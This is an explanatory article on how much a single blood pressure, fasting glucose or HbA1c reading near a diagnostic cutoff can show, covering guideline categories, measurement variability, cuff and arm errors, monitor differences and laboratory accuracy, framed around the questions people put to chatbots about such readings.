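# What one blood pressure, glucose or HbA1c reading near a diagnostic cutoff can support, and how language models should explain it

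## Readings, cutoffs and diagnoses

Hypertension is persistently high blood pressure, and diabetes is persistently high blood glucose. Doctors diagnose both mainly by comparing measurements with cutoffs, the values at which a guideline moves a person from one category to the next. In the United States, one cutoff for blood pressure is 130/80. For HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, the cutoff for diabetes is 6.5%. Blood pressure and glucose change from hour to hour and day to day, and instruments add some random error, so one measurement close to a cutoff is weak evidence of which side a person is usually on. People now often ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what such a measurement means.

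Suppose a user asks, "My blood pressure was 132/78 at the pharmacy, do I have hypertension?" The user wants a yes or no and has one reading, meaning one value measured on one occasion. At least three claims could seem to answer the question, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

### Three claims about one reading

At minimum, a model can say which range a reading of 132/78 falls in. Checking this requires only the reading, a table of categories and one rule for using the table. Under the American categories, a systolic pressure (the first number) of 132 is in the stage 1 hypertension range, while a diastolic pressure (the second number) of 78 is below it. When the two numbers fall in different categories, the higher one applies, according to Merck Manuals' *Classification of Blood Pressure in Adults*, so the reading is in the stage 1 range. If the user copied the reading correctly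 and the model says which table it is using, that statement is true regardless of the user's health.

A stronger claim is that the user's usual level lies in the stage 1 range. The usual level is the average that a person's readings would approach if someone measured them correctly many times over a short period, and nobody observes it directly. Someone whose usual systolic pressure is 126 can easily get a reading of 132 at a pharmacy, and so can someone whose usual pressure is 137. We can't tell these two people apart from the user's message, because the user doesn't mention any earlier readings, whether they sat down first, or what sort of cuff the machine has.

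The strongest claim a model can make in reply is that the user has hypertension. This is a diagnosis of the person rather than a description of the reading. It is justified only if the user's usual blood pressure is above the cutoff and the guideline's requirements for diagnosis are met, which generally means repeated measurements, preferably with some taken outside the clinic.

That extra demand can matter a good deal even when the usual level is clear, as it does with HbA1c. The result depends on red blood cells as well as glucose, and in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, the American Diabetes Association's Professional Practice Committee (2025) warns that the test may not suit people who have anaemia or are on haemodialysis. Such a person could get 6.6% month after month, which would put their usual HbA1c in the diabetes range beyond reasonable doubt, and still might not have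 the glucose levels that the word diabetes refers to.

A single reading is occasionally enough for a diagnosis. The same committee accepts one glucose value of 200 mg/dL or more, taken at any time of day, if the person also has classic symptoms of diabetes such as excessive thirst, frequent urination and unexplained weight loss. The symptoms provide supporting evidence that is missing when someone who feels well has a single blood pressure reading of 132/78.

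Some of the confusion between ranges and diagnoses comes from vocabulary. The American blood pressure table names two of its ranges after the disease, so "your reading is stage 1 hypertension" is loose shorthand for the range the reading falls in, but most people would hear a diagnosis. "Prediabetes" can be misunderstood in the same way. Telling someone with a single reading of 128/76 that they do not have hypertension is also a diagnostic claim, based on equally thin evidence.

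### What the numbers measure

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the arteries, and the pressure there rises to a peak (systolic pressure) and then falls to a low point (diastolic pressure) before the next beat. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the height of a mercury column that the pressure would hold up.

Fasting glucose is the concentration of glucose in plasma, the liquid part of the blood, in a sample taken from a vein after at least eight hours without calories. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and most others in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Dividing a value in mg/dL by 18 converts it to mmol/L. Blood from a fingertip can give a different value from blood from a vein, so a morning finger-prick reading of 126 mg/dL on a home meter is not quite the measurement the diagnostic cutoff applies to.

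HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin throughout a red cell's life of about 120 days, so the result reflects a weighted average of blood glucose in which recent weeks count for more. Laboratories report HbA1c as a percentage or in millimoles per mole (mmol/mol). The percentage equals 0.0915 times the mmol/mol figure, plus 2.15, so 48 mmol/mol is the same result as 6.5%.

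### Where the cutoffs lie

The American blood pressure categories in the table below come from *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025), which the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology published with eleven other bodies. The European categories come from the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline, as *European Hypertension Guidelines* (Zeniodi, Tsaganos and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The glucose and HbA1c values are the American Diabetes Association's for 2026 and apply to people who are not pregnant. The two-hour glucose in the last row is measured in plasma two hours after a drink containing 75 grams of glucose.

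| Measurement | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, American 2025 (mmHg) | Normal: below 120 and below 80 | Elevated: 120–129 and below 80. Stage 1 hypertension: 130–139 or 80–89 | Stage 2 hypertension: 140 or more, or 90 or more |
| Blood pressure, European 2024 (mmHg) | Non-elevated: below 120 and below 70 | Elevated: 120–139 or 70–89 | Hypertension: 140 or more, or 90 or more |
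| Fasting glucose, ADA 2026 | Below 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L) | Prediabetes: 100–125 mg/dL (5.6–6.9 mmol/L) | Diabetes: 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more |
| HbA1c, ADA 2026 | Below 5.7% (39 mmol/mol) | Prediabetes: 5.7–6.4% (39–47 mmol/mol) | Diabetes: 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) or more |
| Two-hour glucose, ADA 2026 | Below 140 mg/dL (7.8 mmol/L) | Prediabetes: 140–199 mg/dL (7.8–11.0 mmol/L) | Diabetes: 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) or more |

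The pharmacy reading of 132/78 is thus in the stage 1 hypertension range under the American guideline and in the elevated range under the 2024 European one. The European Society of Hypertension published a separate guideline in 2023, and *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* (Pastore, Bellagamba and colleagues, 2025) lists its category for systolic pressures in the 130s as "high–normal". The 2024 European guideline is stricter than the American one for some readings. For example, it classifies 118/74 as elevated rather than normal, because its elevated range starts at a diastolic pressure of 70.

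Committees can agree on different cutoffs because the underlying risk doesn't jump at any particular value. Risk rises continuously with blood pressure, even within the normal range, and the American Diabetes Association's committee describes the risk associated with glucose and HbA1c in the same way. The European societies kept their cutoff for hypertension at 140/90 because the evidence that treatment helps is strongest above it, while the American bodies start hypertension at 130/80.

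The American and European guidelines differ less in treatment than in how they define hypertension. In the American guideline, Jones and colleagues recommend drugs at 130/80 for people who already have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, or whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5%. For everyone else between 130/80 and 140/90, they recommend first trying three to six months of lifestyle changes, such as diet and exercise. The European Society of Cardiology also allows drugs from 130/80 for people at high enough risk, if three months of such changes have not worked. So a healthy, low-risk person whose usual pressure is 132/78 would not start drugs immediately under either guideline, though only the American one would classify this person as having hypertension. The American treatment rules also refer throughout to "average" blood pressure, meaning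 something like the usual level, so a single pharmacy reading is not enough to apply them.

Where a committee sets a cutoff also determines how many people have usual levels near it. The American criteria have not changed since 2017, and under them 46.7% of US adults have high blood pressure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). With nearly half of adults on one side of the cutoff, a great many people must have usual levels within a few points of it.

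### What separates a reading from the usual level

It helps to write a reading as a sum:

reading = usual level + bias + biological variation + analytical variation

Biological variation is change in the quantity itself within one person, from hour to hour or day to day. Someone who has just hurried across a car park has a higher blood pressure than the same person after ten minutes in a chair, and even a perfect instrument would show the difference. Analytical variation is the scatter that the instrument or laboratory method adds. If a laboratory splits one tube of blood in two and tests both halves, the results will often differ slightly. Both kinds raise some readings and lower others, so averaging many readings tends to cancel them out.

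Bias shifts readings in one direction. A cuff that is too small for the arm gives blood pressure readings that are too high. A glucose sample that waits too long before processing gives a falsely low result, because blood cells keep consuming glucose inside the tube. Repeating the same test in the same way does not cancel these errors, and it can make a person more confident in a wrong result. A different cuff or a different kind of test is more likely to reveal them. This is one reason the diabetes committee wants clinicians to look for a cause when someone's glucose and HbA1c results persistently disagree.

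The pharmacy reading of 132 could come from different usual systolic pressures, and the user sees only the total. In one invented example, the usual pressure is 126, a tight cuff adds 3, the walk to the shop adds 4, and the machine's random error subtracts 1. In another, the usual pressure is 135, there is no bias, a relaxed moment subtracts 4, and the machine's random error adds 1.

Researchers use the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, to compare how much different measurements scatter. The standard deviation is a typical distance between a reading and the mean. When readings follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the mean. If a person's fasting glucose has a mean of 100 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, the CV is 5%.

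The CV for HbA1c is easy to misread when the result is itself a percentage. A CV of 2% at an HbA1c of 6.5% means a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, not 2. The CV also depends on the unit, because the conversion between the two HbA1c scales includes an added constant. The same scatter gives a CV of about 3% in mmol/mol, so CVs from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same scale.

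The diabetes committee rates variability within one person as high for glucose and low for HbA1c. This is roughly what one would expect, since HbA1c reflects average glucose over several weeks. Even with low variability, an HbA1c result right at the cutoff could fall on the wrong side of it.

### How many people ask

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. The margin of error is three percentage points. About 13% of all adults had given an AI tool personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. In a separate poll that May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

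The largest figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the service. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, and lists understanding a lab result first among its examples. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks earlier, gave 230 million. The two announcements describe the questions slightly differently, so growth may not explain the whole difference. Both totals cover health questions of every kind, and neither the announcements nor the polls count questions about results near a cutoff separately.

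The reasons people gave in KFF's March poll are more directly relevant to the pharmacy question. Among those who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18% of users overall and 38% of those under 30. These people may find it hard to arrange a second measurement under good conditions. Of the adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

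## Why blood pressure readings differ

If the person who got 132/78 at the pharmacy stays in the chair and measures again, the second reading might be 128/76. A week later, the systolic reading on the same machine might be 121 or 143, even though the person's health hasn't changed. The size of the difference to expect depends on how much time passes between readings and on what else changes, such as the place, arm position, cuff or machine.

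### Within one visit

Pressure in the arteries shifts with breathing and small movements, so its peak varies from one heartbeat to the next. An automatic cuff needs several heartbeats to produce one reading, so each reading covers less than a minute of a person's day.

Warneke, Lebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement*, tracked blood pressure over the next half hour. They tested 65 healthy adults, average age 25, on four days each, using two validated monitors in random order. At each visit they took one reading within about three minutes of the person sitting down and then, after ten minutes of rest, four more at three-minute intervals.

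After the rest, consecutive systolic readings from the same person differed by 3 to 5 mmHg on average, with no clear trend. The reading on arrival was on average 5 to 8 mmHg higher than the first rested reading and 7 to 9 mmHg higher than the last. Lack of rest probably explains most of this excess, because the first reading after the rest was already within 2 mmHg of the fourth. The design can't fully rule out a reaction to the cuff, because the arrival reading was also the first time the cuff was inflated that day. Earlier studies that Warneke and colleagues cite put the effect of too little rest at 4.2 to 11.6 mmHg, so the result isn't limited to people in their twenties.

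The same paper reports standard errors of measurement below about 1 mmHg for rested readings, which would make a single reading look far more precise than it is. These figures don't match the paper's formula. For the first two rested readings on one monitor, the formula gives about 2.8 mmHg, but the paper reports 0.73. The average differences between readings are a safer guide to precision.

### From morning to evening and from visit to visit

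Blood pressure also follows a daily cycle, falling during sleep and rising around waking. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Effects of Antihypertensive Drug Classes on Home and Office Blood Pressure*, studied 495 patients with hypertension who measured themselves at home every morning and evening for a week before each clinic visit. Systolic pressure changed by an average of about 9 mmHg from one home reading to the next, about twice the change that Warneke and colleagues found over three minutes in younger, healthier people. Someone who always measures at 8 a.m. will get a good estimate of their blood pressure at that hour but will miss part of this variation.

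Differences between clinic visits are even larger. *Novel approaches to define responders to interventional treatment in hypertension* (Schmieder, Hettrick and colleagues, 2024) describes 434 people who attended two screening visits for the SPYRAL HTN-ON MED trial but were not randomised. Their systolic pressure differed by an average of 10.7 mmHg between the visits, although nobody's medication had changed.

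*Quantifying Blood Pressure Visit-to-Visit Variability in the Real-World Setting* (Lu, Linderman and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger set of readings from ordinary care. It covers 537,218 adults in the Yale New Haven Health System, who made an average of 13.3 visits each over 2.4 years. An earlier version of the study, *The Challenges of Episodic Office-based Blood Pressure Measurement* (2021), gives the average difference between two visits as 11.6 mmHg. Schmieder and colleagues quote this figure to support their own and attribute it to a drug trial data set, but the study they cite is the Yale one.

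### From differences to a standard deviation

These average differences can be converted to a standard deviation, which is more useful for judging a single reading. The conversion works only if the averages ignore direction, so that a rise of 10 and a fall of 10 average to 10, not zero. The Yale figure ignores direction; when Lu and colleagues kept the signs, the average was only −0.7 mmHg. Schmieder and colleagues report ±10.7 as the mean magnitude of the difference, which very probably also ignores direction.

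Assume that one person's readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the deviations at two visits are independent. Variances add, so the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average distance from zero is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation. Therefore:

mean absolute difference = √2 × √(2/π) × σ ≈ 1.128 × σ

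Dividing 10.7 by 1.128 gives a standard deviation of 9.5 mmHg for the SPYRAL patients, and dividing 11.6 by the same number gives 10.3 mmHg for the Yale patients. Lu and colleagues also calculated each person's standard deviation directly from their visits. The average was 10.6 mmHg, with a coefficient of variation of 8%. So 10 mmHg is a reasonable round figure for the standard deviation of a single systolic reading at a clinic. If the ±10.7 were instead the standard deviation of the differences, the SPYRAL figure would drop to 7.6 mmHg, but the Yale figures would not change.

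An older, much smaller data set is consistent with this. Padfield (2010), in *The case for home monitoring in hypertension*, shows results for 85 people measured twice, two weeks apart, with no change in treatment. The group's average hardly changed, but individuals' two readings differed by up to 30 mmHg. If one person's readings have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, about three people in 85 should differ by that much through chance alone.

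Variation this large can easily hide a drug's effect. If a medicine truly lowers someone's systolic pressure by 10 mmHg, the next visit would show a drop of 5 mmHg or less 37% of the time and no drop 25% of the time, according to the Yale results reported in the American Heart Association's *Blood pressure measurements in the clinic may vary widely between doctor's visits* (2023).

### Who varies more

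The figure of 10 mmHg will be wrong for many individuals, and two further studies help to show the range. In *Measuring Blood Pressure for Decision Making and Quality Reporting*, Powers, Olsen and colleagues (2011) followed 444 American veterans with hypertension, mostly men in their sixties. *Blood Pressure Variability and Cardiovascular Risk* covers older adults in a trial of the cholesterol drug pravastatin. In the table below, the standard deviations for Warneke, Cho and Schmieder are average differences divided by 1.128, and the others are as reported in the studies.

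| Study | People | Systolic readings compared | Standard deviation (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warneke and colleagues | Healthy, average age 25 | Rested, three minutes apart | 3–4 |
| Warneke and colleagues | Healthy, average age 25 | On arrival, different days | 6 |
| Cho and colleagues | Treated for hypertension | Home, morning and evening | 8 |
| Schmieder and colleagues | Candidates for a hypertension trial | Two screening visits | 9.5 |
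| Lu and colleagues | Patients in routine care, average age 53 | Clinic visits over 2.4 years | 10.6 |
| Powers and colleagues | Veterans with hypertension | Home, over 30 days | 10.8 |
| Cho and colleagues | Treated for hypertension | Clinic visits | 12.5 |
| Powers and colleagues | Veterans with hypertension | Clinic, over 30 days | 12.7 |
| *Blood Pressure Variability and Cardiovascular Risk* | Older adults | First five trial measurements | 13.6 |

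Readings tend to vary less in young, healthy people measured under careful conditions than in older people with hypertension measured in ordinary clinics. Some of the variation may reflect real changes in blood pressure. The Yale standard deviation includes the effects of any weight gain or new drugs over 2.4 years. The SPYRAL figure excludes medication changes and is only slightly lower, so such changes probably don't inflate the Yale figure much.

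Readings also vary more at higher blood pressures. In the American Heart Association's account of the Yale study, the average difference between visits was 6.3 mmHg for people in the normal range and 32.3 mmHg for people above 180. The second figure may be partly due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low reading to be followed by one nearer the average. If the researchers grouped people by one of the two readings being compared, many of those above 180 had a reading that was unusually high for them. For a usual systolic pressure near 130, the Yale coefficient of variation of 8% again gives a standard deviation of a little over 10 mmHg.

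Knowing a person's age, sex and medical history does little to help predict how much their blood pressure will differ between visits. These and the other characteristics that Lu and colleagues examined explained only 4% of the variance in their measure of those differences.

Diastolic pressure varies by fewer mmHg than systolic pressure. In the Korean patients whom Cho and colleagues studied, it changed by just under 10 mmHg on average between clinic readings and by about 6 mmHg between home readings. A change of either size could still move the pharmacy reading over the American cutoff, because its diastolic value of 78 is only 2 mmHg below it.

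### At the clinic and at home

Many people have higher blood pressure in a clinic than elsewhere. Doctors call this the white-coat effect. Someone whose blood pressure is in the hypertension range at the clinic but not outside it has white-coat hypertension. In masked hypertension, clinic readings are below the cutoff and readings in daily life are above it.

Both terms describe a person's usual blood pressure in two settings, and one reading from each setting is not enough to show that either term applies. If each reading has a standard deviation of about 10 mmHg, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14 mmHg. Someone who gets 136 at the clinic and 124 at home that evening may have a white-coat effect, or the 12 mmHg difference may be random variation.

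Averages of many readings show that blood pressure does differ between clinic and home, often by a lot. In the study by Cho and colleagues, patients averaged about 137 mmHg at the clinic and just under 124 mmHg at home. Hurried measurement can't easily explain the gap, since staff used a validated automatic monitor in a quiet area after at least five minutes of rest. Among the veterans studied by Powers and colleagues, 52% had a clinic average at least 10 mmHg above their home average, and 5% had one at least 10 mmHg below it. All the veterans already had a diagnosis of hypertension, and the researchers had chosen them because their earlier clinic readings were high, so these percentages don't estimate how common white-coat and masked hypertension are in the population.

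Powers and colleagues also had research staff take two resting readings from each veteran, five minutes apart, with a third type of monitor. In the first 30 days, the average systolic pressure was 145 mmHg in routine clinic measurements, 135 at home and 129 in the research measurements. Only a third of the patients fell on the same side of the treatment goal by all three methods.

The research readings were lower than the home ones, whereas a simple white-coat effect would have raised them. So at least some of the excess in the routine clinic readings probably came from how staff took them or from the machines, not from nerves. The Korean results suggest that careful measurement doesn't always close the gap. The two studies are hard to reconcile in detail, and their patients, monitors and procedures all differed.

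A person's blood pressure in daily life matters more for health than their blood pressure in a clinic. Padfield notes that averages from monitors worn for 24 hours predict heart attacks and strokes better than clinic readings do, though perhaps only because they combine so many measurements. This is partly why guidelines recommend readings from outside the clinic before most diagnoses.

### Arm position and cuff size

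Two randomised crossover trials, in which every participant went through each condition in random order, measured the effects of common mistakes in technique.

Arm position can change a blood pressure reading. In a study described by Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024), researchers measured 133 adults with the arm supported on a desk, resting in the lap and hanging at the side. Before each set of three readings, participants walked for two minutes and then sat for five. Average readings (systolic/diastolic) were 3.9/4.0 mmHg higher with the arm in the lap and 6.5/4.4 mmHg higher with it at the side than with it on the desk, the recommended position. *Improper arm position results in significantly higher blood pressure readings* (I.M. Matters, 2024) gives 95% confidence intervals for the systolic increases of 2.5 to 5.2 mmHg for the lap and 5.1 to 7.9 mmHg for the side.

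Gravity accounts for much of this. When the cuff is below the heart, the weight of the blood between them raises the pressure in the arm by roughly 0.8 mmHg per centimetre of height, so a cuff 8 centimetres too low would add about 6 mmHg. If the pharmacy customer's arm was hanging down, the average correction would turn 132/78 into about 126/74, moving the reading from the stage 1 range to the elevated range. People shouldn't correct their own readings this way, because the effect varies from person to person, but the example shows that arm position alone can change the category.

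The cuff can matter more than the arm. *Effects of Cuff Size on the Accuracy of Blood Pressure Readings* (2023) reports a trial of 195 adults in Baltimore, which compared a regular cuff with one that fitted the participant's arm. The regular cuff gave these errors in systolic pressure:

| Cuff the person needed | Average error with a regular cuff (mmHg) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 | −5.6 to −1.7 |
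| Large | +4.8 | 3.0 to 6.6 |
| Extra-large | +19.5 | 16.1 to 22.9 |

A cuff that is too small for the arm has to inflate to a higher pressure to squeeze the artery shut, and the monitor records that higher pressure. If the error is 19.5 mmHg, someone who needs an extra-large cuff but is measured with a regular one could get a systolic reading of 132 when their true pressure is about 113. For a thin person, a regular cuff could be too large and give a falsely reassuring low reading.

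The choice of arm can also change which category a reading falls into. Many people have somewhat different pressures in their left and right arms, and guidelines suggest using the arm with the higher reading. *Higher Arm Versus Lower Arm Systolic Blood Pressure and Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled data on more than 50,000 people and found that using the higher-reading arm instead of the lower-reading one moved 12% of them from below to above the thresholds for diagnosing hypertension. Some errors in technique, such as relying on the lower-reading arm, can therefore make blood pressure seem lower than it is.

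### The monitor

Most automatic monitors are oscillometric. The cuff squeezes the artery, and a sensor picks up small pulses in the cuff's pressure as blood pushes past. These pulses are strongest when the cuff's pressure is near the average pressure in the artery. The monitor calculates systolic and diastolic pressure from the pattern of pulses, using a formula the manufacturer usually keeps secret. Monitors with different formulas can give different readings for the same blood pressure.

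In the study by Warneke and colleagues, participants averaged 112/70 mmHg on a Welch Allyn monitor and 123/76 mmHg on a Boso monitor after ten minutes of rest. The systolic gap was larger on arrival, at nearly 13 mmHg. By the American categories, the typical participant's rested blood pressure was normal on the Welch Allyn and elevated on the Boso. Both monitors had passed formal validation, and each gave fairly consistent results, with rested averages from two different days typically differing by about 4 mmHg.

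Warneke and colleagues warn against expecting a 13 mmHg gap between any two monitors. They tested only two models, and the cuffs differed too. The Welch Allyn monitor came with three cuff sizes, while the Boso used one wide-range cuff. The study had no reference measurement, so it can't show which monitor was more accurate, but it does show that two validated monitors aren't necessarily interchangeable.

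Watches and other cuffless devices typically infer blood pressure from the pulse signal at the wrist or finger, often after calibration against an ordinary cuff. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 American guideline, advises against relying on them for accurate measurements until they become more precise and reliable. Some watches warn of possible hypertension without showing a number. Such an alert is a reason to measure with a cuff, but it can't be matched to a category in the table.

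### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging reduces random scatter, but it matters when the person takes the readings. Suppose the total standard deviation is 10 mmHg and the part that changes from minute to minute has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, about the level in the study of young adults. The rest, which stays roughly constant during a visit and changes between visits, then has a standard deviation of about 9.2 mmHg. These are the results of averaging, if readings on different days are independent:

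| Readings averaged | Standard deviation of the average (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| Two in the same visit | 9.6 |
| Ten in the same visit | 9.3 |
| One on each of two days | 7.1 |
| One on each of five days | 4.5 |

Taking a second reading at the pharmacy is worthwhile, particularly if the customer had only just sat down before the first, but a reading on another day adds far more information. Powers and colleagues found that most of the benefit of averaging came within the first five or six readings.

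Averaging many readings over 24 hours also leaves much of the year-to-year variation. Mancia, Facchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison between visit-to-visit office and 24-h blood pressure variability*, analysed yearly measurements from 1,114 people under treatment for hypertension. Their 24-hour systolic averages varied only about 20% less from year to year than their clinic readings did. Some of the remaining variation was presumably real change over the years, which averaging within a day cannot remove. By contrast, Padfield reports that the average of 20 to 25 home readings, usually taken over about a week, is at least twice as reproducible as a clinic reading.

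A measurement error is scatter if it varies between visits and bias if it repeats. If one nurse supports the patient's arm on a desk and another lets it hang, the readings vary more between visits, and the Yale figure of 10.6 mmHg probably includes a good deal of this variation. If the arm hangs every time, the error is the same at each visit and cancels out when researchers subtract one reading from another. The standard deviation of 10 mmHg therefore leaves out constant bias.

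Suppose the pharmacy customer needs an extra-large cuff but uses the same machine, with its regular cuff, on five different days. Averaging the five readings reduces the random error from about 10 mmHg to 4.5 mmHg, but the average is still nearly 20 mmHg too high.

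## Why glucose and HbA1c results differ

Suppose the pharmacy customer has a blood test the following week that shows a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 6.5%, each exactly at the cutoff for diabetes. Both results can mislead. Fasting glucose changes from one morning to the next, and the glucose in the sample starts to fall as soon as the blood is in the tube. HbA1c is much steadier, but it depends on red blood cells as well as glucose, so it can be consistently too high or too low.

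### Before the blood sample

A meal raises blood glucose for several hours, so the cutoff of 126 mg/dL applies only to someone who has fasted. Fasting allows water but not coffee with milk and sugar, and the laboratory can't tell from the sample whether the person drank any. A result of 112 mg/dL is in the prediabetes range if the person fasted, but it would be normal an hour after breakfast. Someone who types "glucose 112" into a chatbot may not mention whether they fasted.

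Other things affect glucose even after a proper fast. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* lists stress, recent illness, physical activity, alcohol, smoking and medicines. During an infection, for example, stress hormones make the liver release more glucose, so a test in the same week as a bad flu may give a result above the person's usual level. *Guidelines and Recommendations for Laboratory Analysis* (Sacks, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) reports that fasting glucose is also higher on average in the morning than in the afternoon, so afternoon testing would miss many cases of diabetes.

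Eating very little carbohydrate in the days before a two-hour glucose test can cause a falsely high result, even in someone who cut back hoping to lower it. The American Diabetes Association's committee therefore advises eating at least 150 grams of carbohydrate a day for the three days before the test.

### Glucose loss in the tube

Sacks and colleagues report that an unprocessed blood sample loses an average of 5% to 7% of its glucose an hour, or roughly 10 mg/dL. The loss is faster in warm conditions or when the sample contains many white cells. If a sample starts at 130 mg/dL, in the diabetes range, and loses 6% in an hour, the laboratory will measure 122 mg/dL, in the prediabetes range.

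Many clinics use tubes containing sodium fluoride to prevent glucose loss in the sample, but fluoride acts slowly. It blocks an enzyme near the end of the chain of reactions that breaks glucose down, so the earlier steps continue for a while. In the first hour, glucose falls almost as fast with fluoride as without it, and it can keep falling for up to four hours before stabilising.

Staff can better preserve the glucose in a sample by putting the tube in icy water immediately and separating the plasma from the cells within 15 to 30 minutes, or by using a tube that also contains citrate. Citrate makes the blood acidic, which immediately stops the enzymes that begin breaking down glucose. In one experiment at body temperature, samples in citrate tubes lost 0.3% of their glucose in two hours and 1.2% in 24 hours. These tubes were not on sale in the United States when Sacks and colleagues wrote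 their guideline.

### Finger-prick meters

In people who have fasted, glucose levels in fingertip blood and blood from a vein differ by only about 2 mg/dL on average. After a glucose drink, the fingertip level is about 30 mg/dL higher than the vein level, probably because tissues take up glucose before the blood reaches the veins. A fingertip reading of 165 mg/dL two hours after the drink might therefore correspond to about 135 mg/dL in a vein, which is below the cutoff for prediabetes.

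For a fasting reading, the meter's own error is usually a bigger problem. These are the two main accuracy standards for home meters, as Sacks and colleagues summarise them:

| Standard | Laboratory result | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| International (ISO 15197) | Below 100 mg/dL | 95% of readings within 15 mg/dL |
| International (ISO 15197) | 100 mg/dL or more | 95% of readings within 15% |
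| US Food and Drug Administration, 2020 | Whole range of the meter | 95% of readings within 15%, and 99% within 20% |

If the laboratory result is 126 mg/dL, a home meter can read anywhere from 107 to 145 mg/dL and still be within the 15% margin that accuracy standards allow. The standards also let one reading in twenty fall outside that margin. In a 2017 study, only two of 17 home meters met the international standard. An unusually high or low proportion of red cells in the blood, vitamin C, paracetamol and high altitude can also affect readings on some models.

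Such errors matter less in the meter's main use, which is helping people with diabetes choose insulin doses. Simulations suggest that a meter with a CV and a bias both below 5% rarely causes a serious dosing error. Deciding whether someone is just above or just below 126 mg/dL requires more precision, and Sacks and colleagues advise against using portable meters for diagnosis.

### Glucose in the laboratory

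Laboratory instruments are much more precise. In a 2019 survey, laboratories using the same method to measure a sample of about 128 mg/dL got results with a CV of 2.7% or less, or at most about 3.5 mg/dL. But when researchers compared results from about 6,000 laboratories with a reference method, they found significant bias in 41% of the groups of laboratories. The largest bias was 13%, which would be 16 mg/dL at the diabetes cutoff.

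Results were more reassuring in a newer survey, the College of American Pathologists' *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026). Every method's average was within about 2 mg/dL of the reference value on all three samples, and CVs were generally below 3%. Methods may have improved, or the laboratories that take part in such surveys may be unusually careful. Either way, a well-run laboratory adds less uncertainty than the person's own variation.

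### How much fasting glucose varies within a person

Most estimates of the biological CV for fasting glucose are close to 5%. *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation studies* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of healthy adults for the European biological variation database and estimated it at 5.0%. The 95% confidence interval was 4.1% to 12.0%, so the true figure could be well above 5%.

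Glucose may also vary more in people near the diabetes cutoff than in healthy volunteers. One study cited by Sacks and colleagues found an average CV of 4.8% in 246 people with normal glucose and 7.1% in 80 people with previously undiagnosed diabetes. In a national American survey, the CV was 5.7% among 685 adults who gave two samples two to four weeks apart, and 8.3% in a larger analysis of the same survey.

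*Continuous glucose monitoring and intrapersonal variability in fasting glucose* (Shilo, Keshet and colleagues, 2024) reports morning glucose measurements from sensors worn under the skin by 8,315 adults without diabetes, for about seven days each. The day-to-day standard deviation averaged 7.5 mg/dL around a mean of 96 mg/dL, a coefficient of variation of nearly 8%. Of the people whose first morning value was normal, 40% would have moved into the prediabetes range and 3% into the diabetes range based on later values.

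The 40% is not the error rate of a single fasting test, because most people had several more mornings on which they could cross the cutoff. The sensors also measure glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in plasma, and their random measurement error contributes to the 7.5 mg/dL. Still, the result strongly suggests that a person's fasting glucose varies from morning to morning, so a single test doesn't reveal one fixed value.

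### Why HbA1c moves less

Because HbA1c reflects weeks of glucose, one unusual day hardly affects it. Suppose someone's glucose is 60 mg/dL above its usual average for one whole day. If each day counts equally, that raises the 90-day average by about 0.7 mg/dL. Sacks and colleagues equate one percentage point of HbA1c with about 29 mg/dL of average glucose, so that day adds only about 0.02 points. Even if the most recent day counted double, the effect would be too small to appear on a report that gives one decimal place.

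For the same reason, the person doesn't need to fast for an HbA1c test, and a stressful morning has no meaningful effect on the result. Whole blood for HbA1c also generally keeps for up to a week in a refrigerator, whereas the glucose in a blood sample can fall measurably within an hour.

Ricós and colleagues put the biological CV for HbA1c at 1.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.5%. At an HbA1c of 6.5%, that is a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. Because HbA1c varies so little within a person, variation from the laboratory matters more.

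### HbA1c in the laboratory

American laboratories regularly measure test samples whose HbA1c values the organisers know. Since January 2025, a result has passed if it is within 8% of the known value, according to NGSP (2026), the US programme that certifies HbA1c methods. For a sample at 6.5%, any result from about 6.0% to 7.0% passes. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to be within 6%, or about 6.1% to 6.9% for the same sample. Most results fall much closer to the known value than these limits require.

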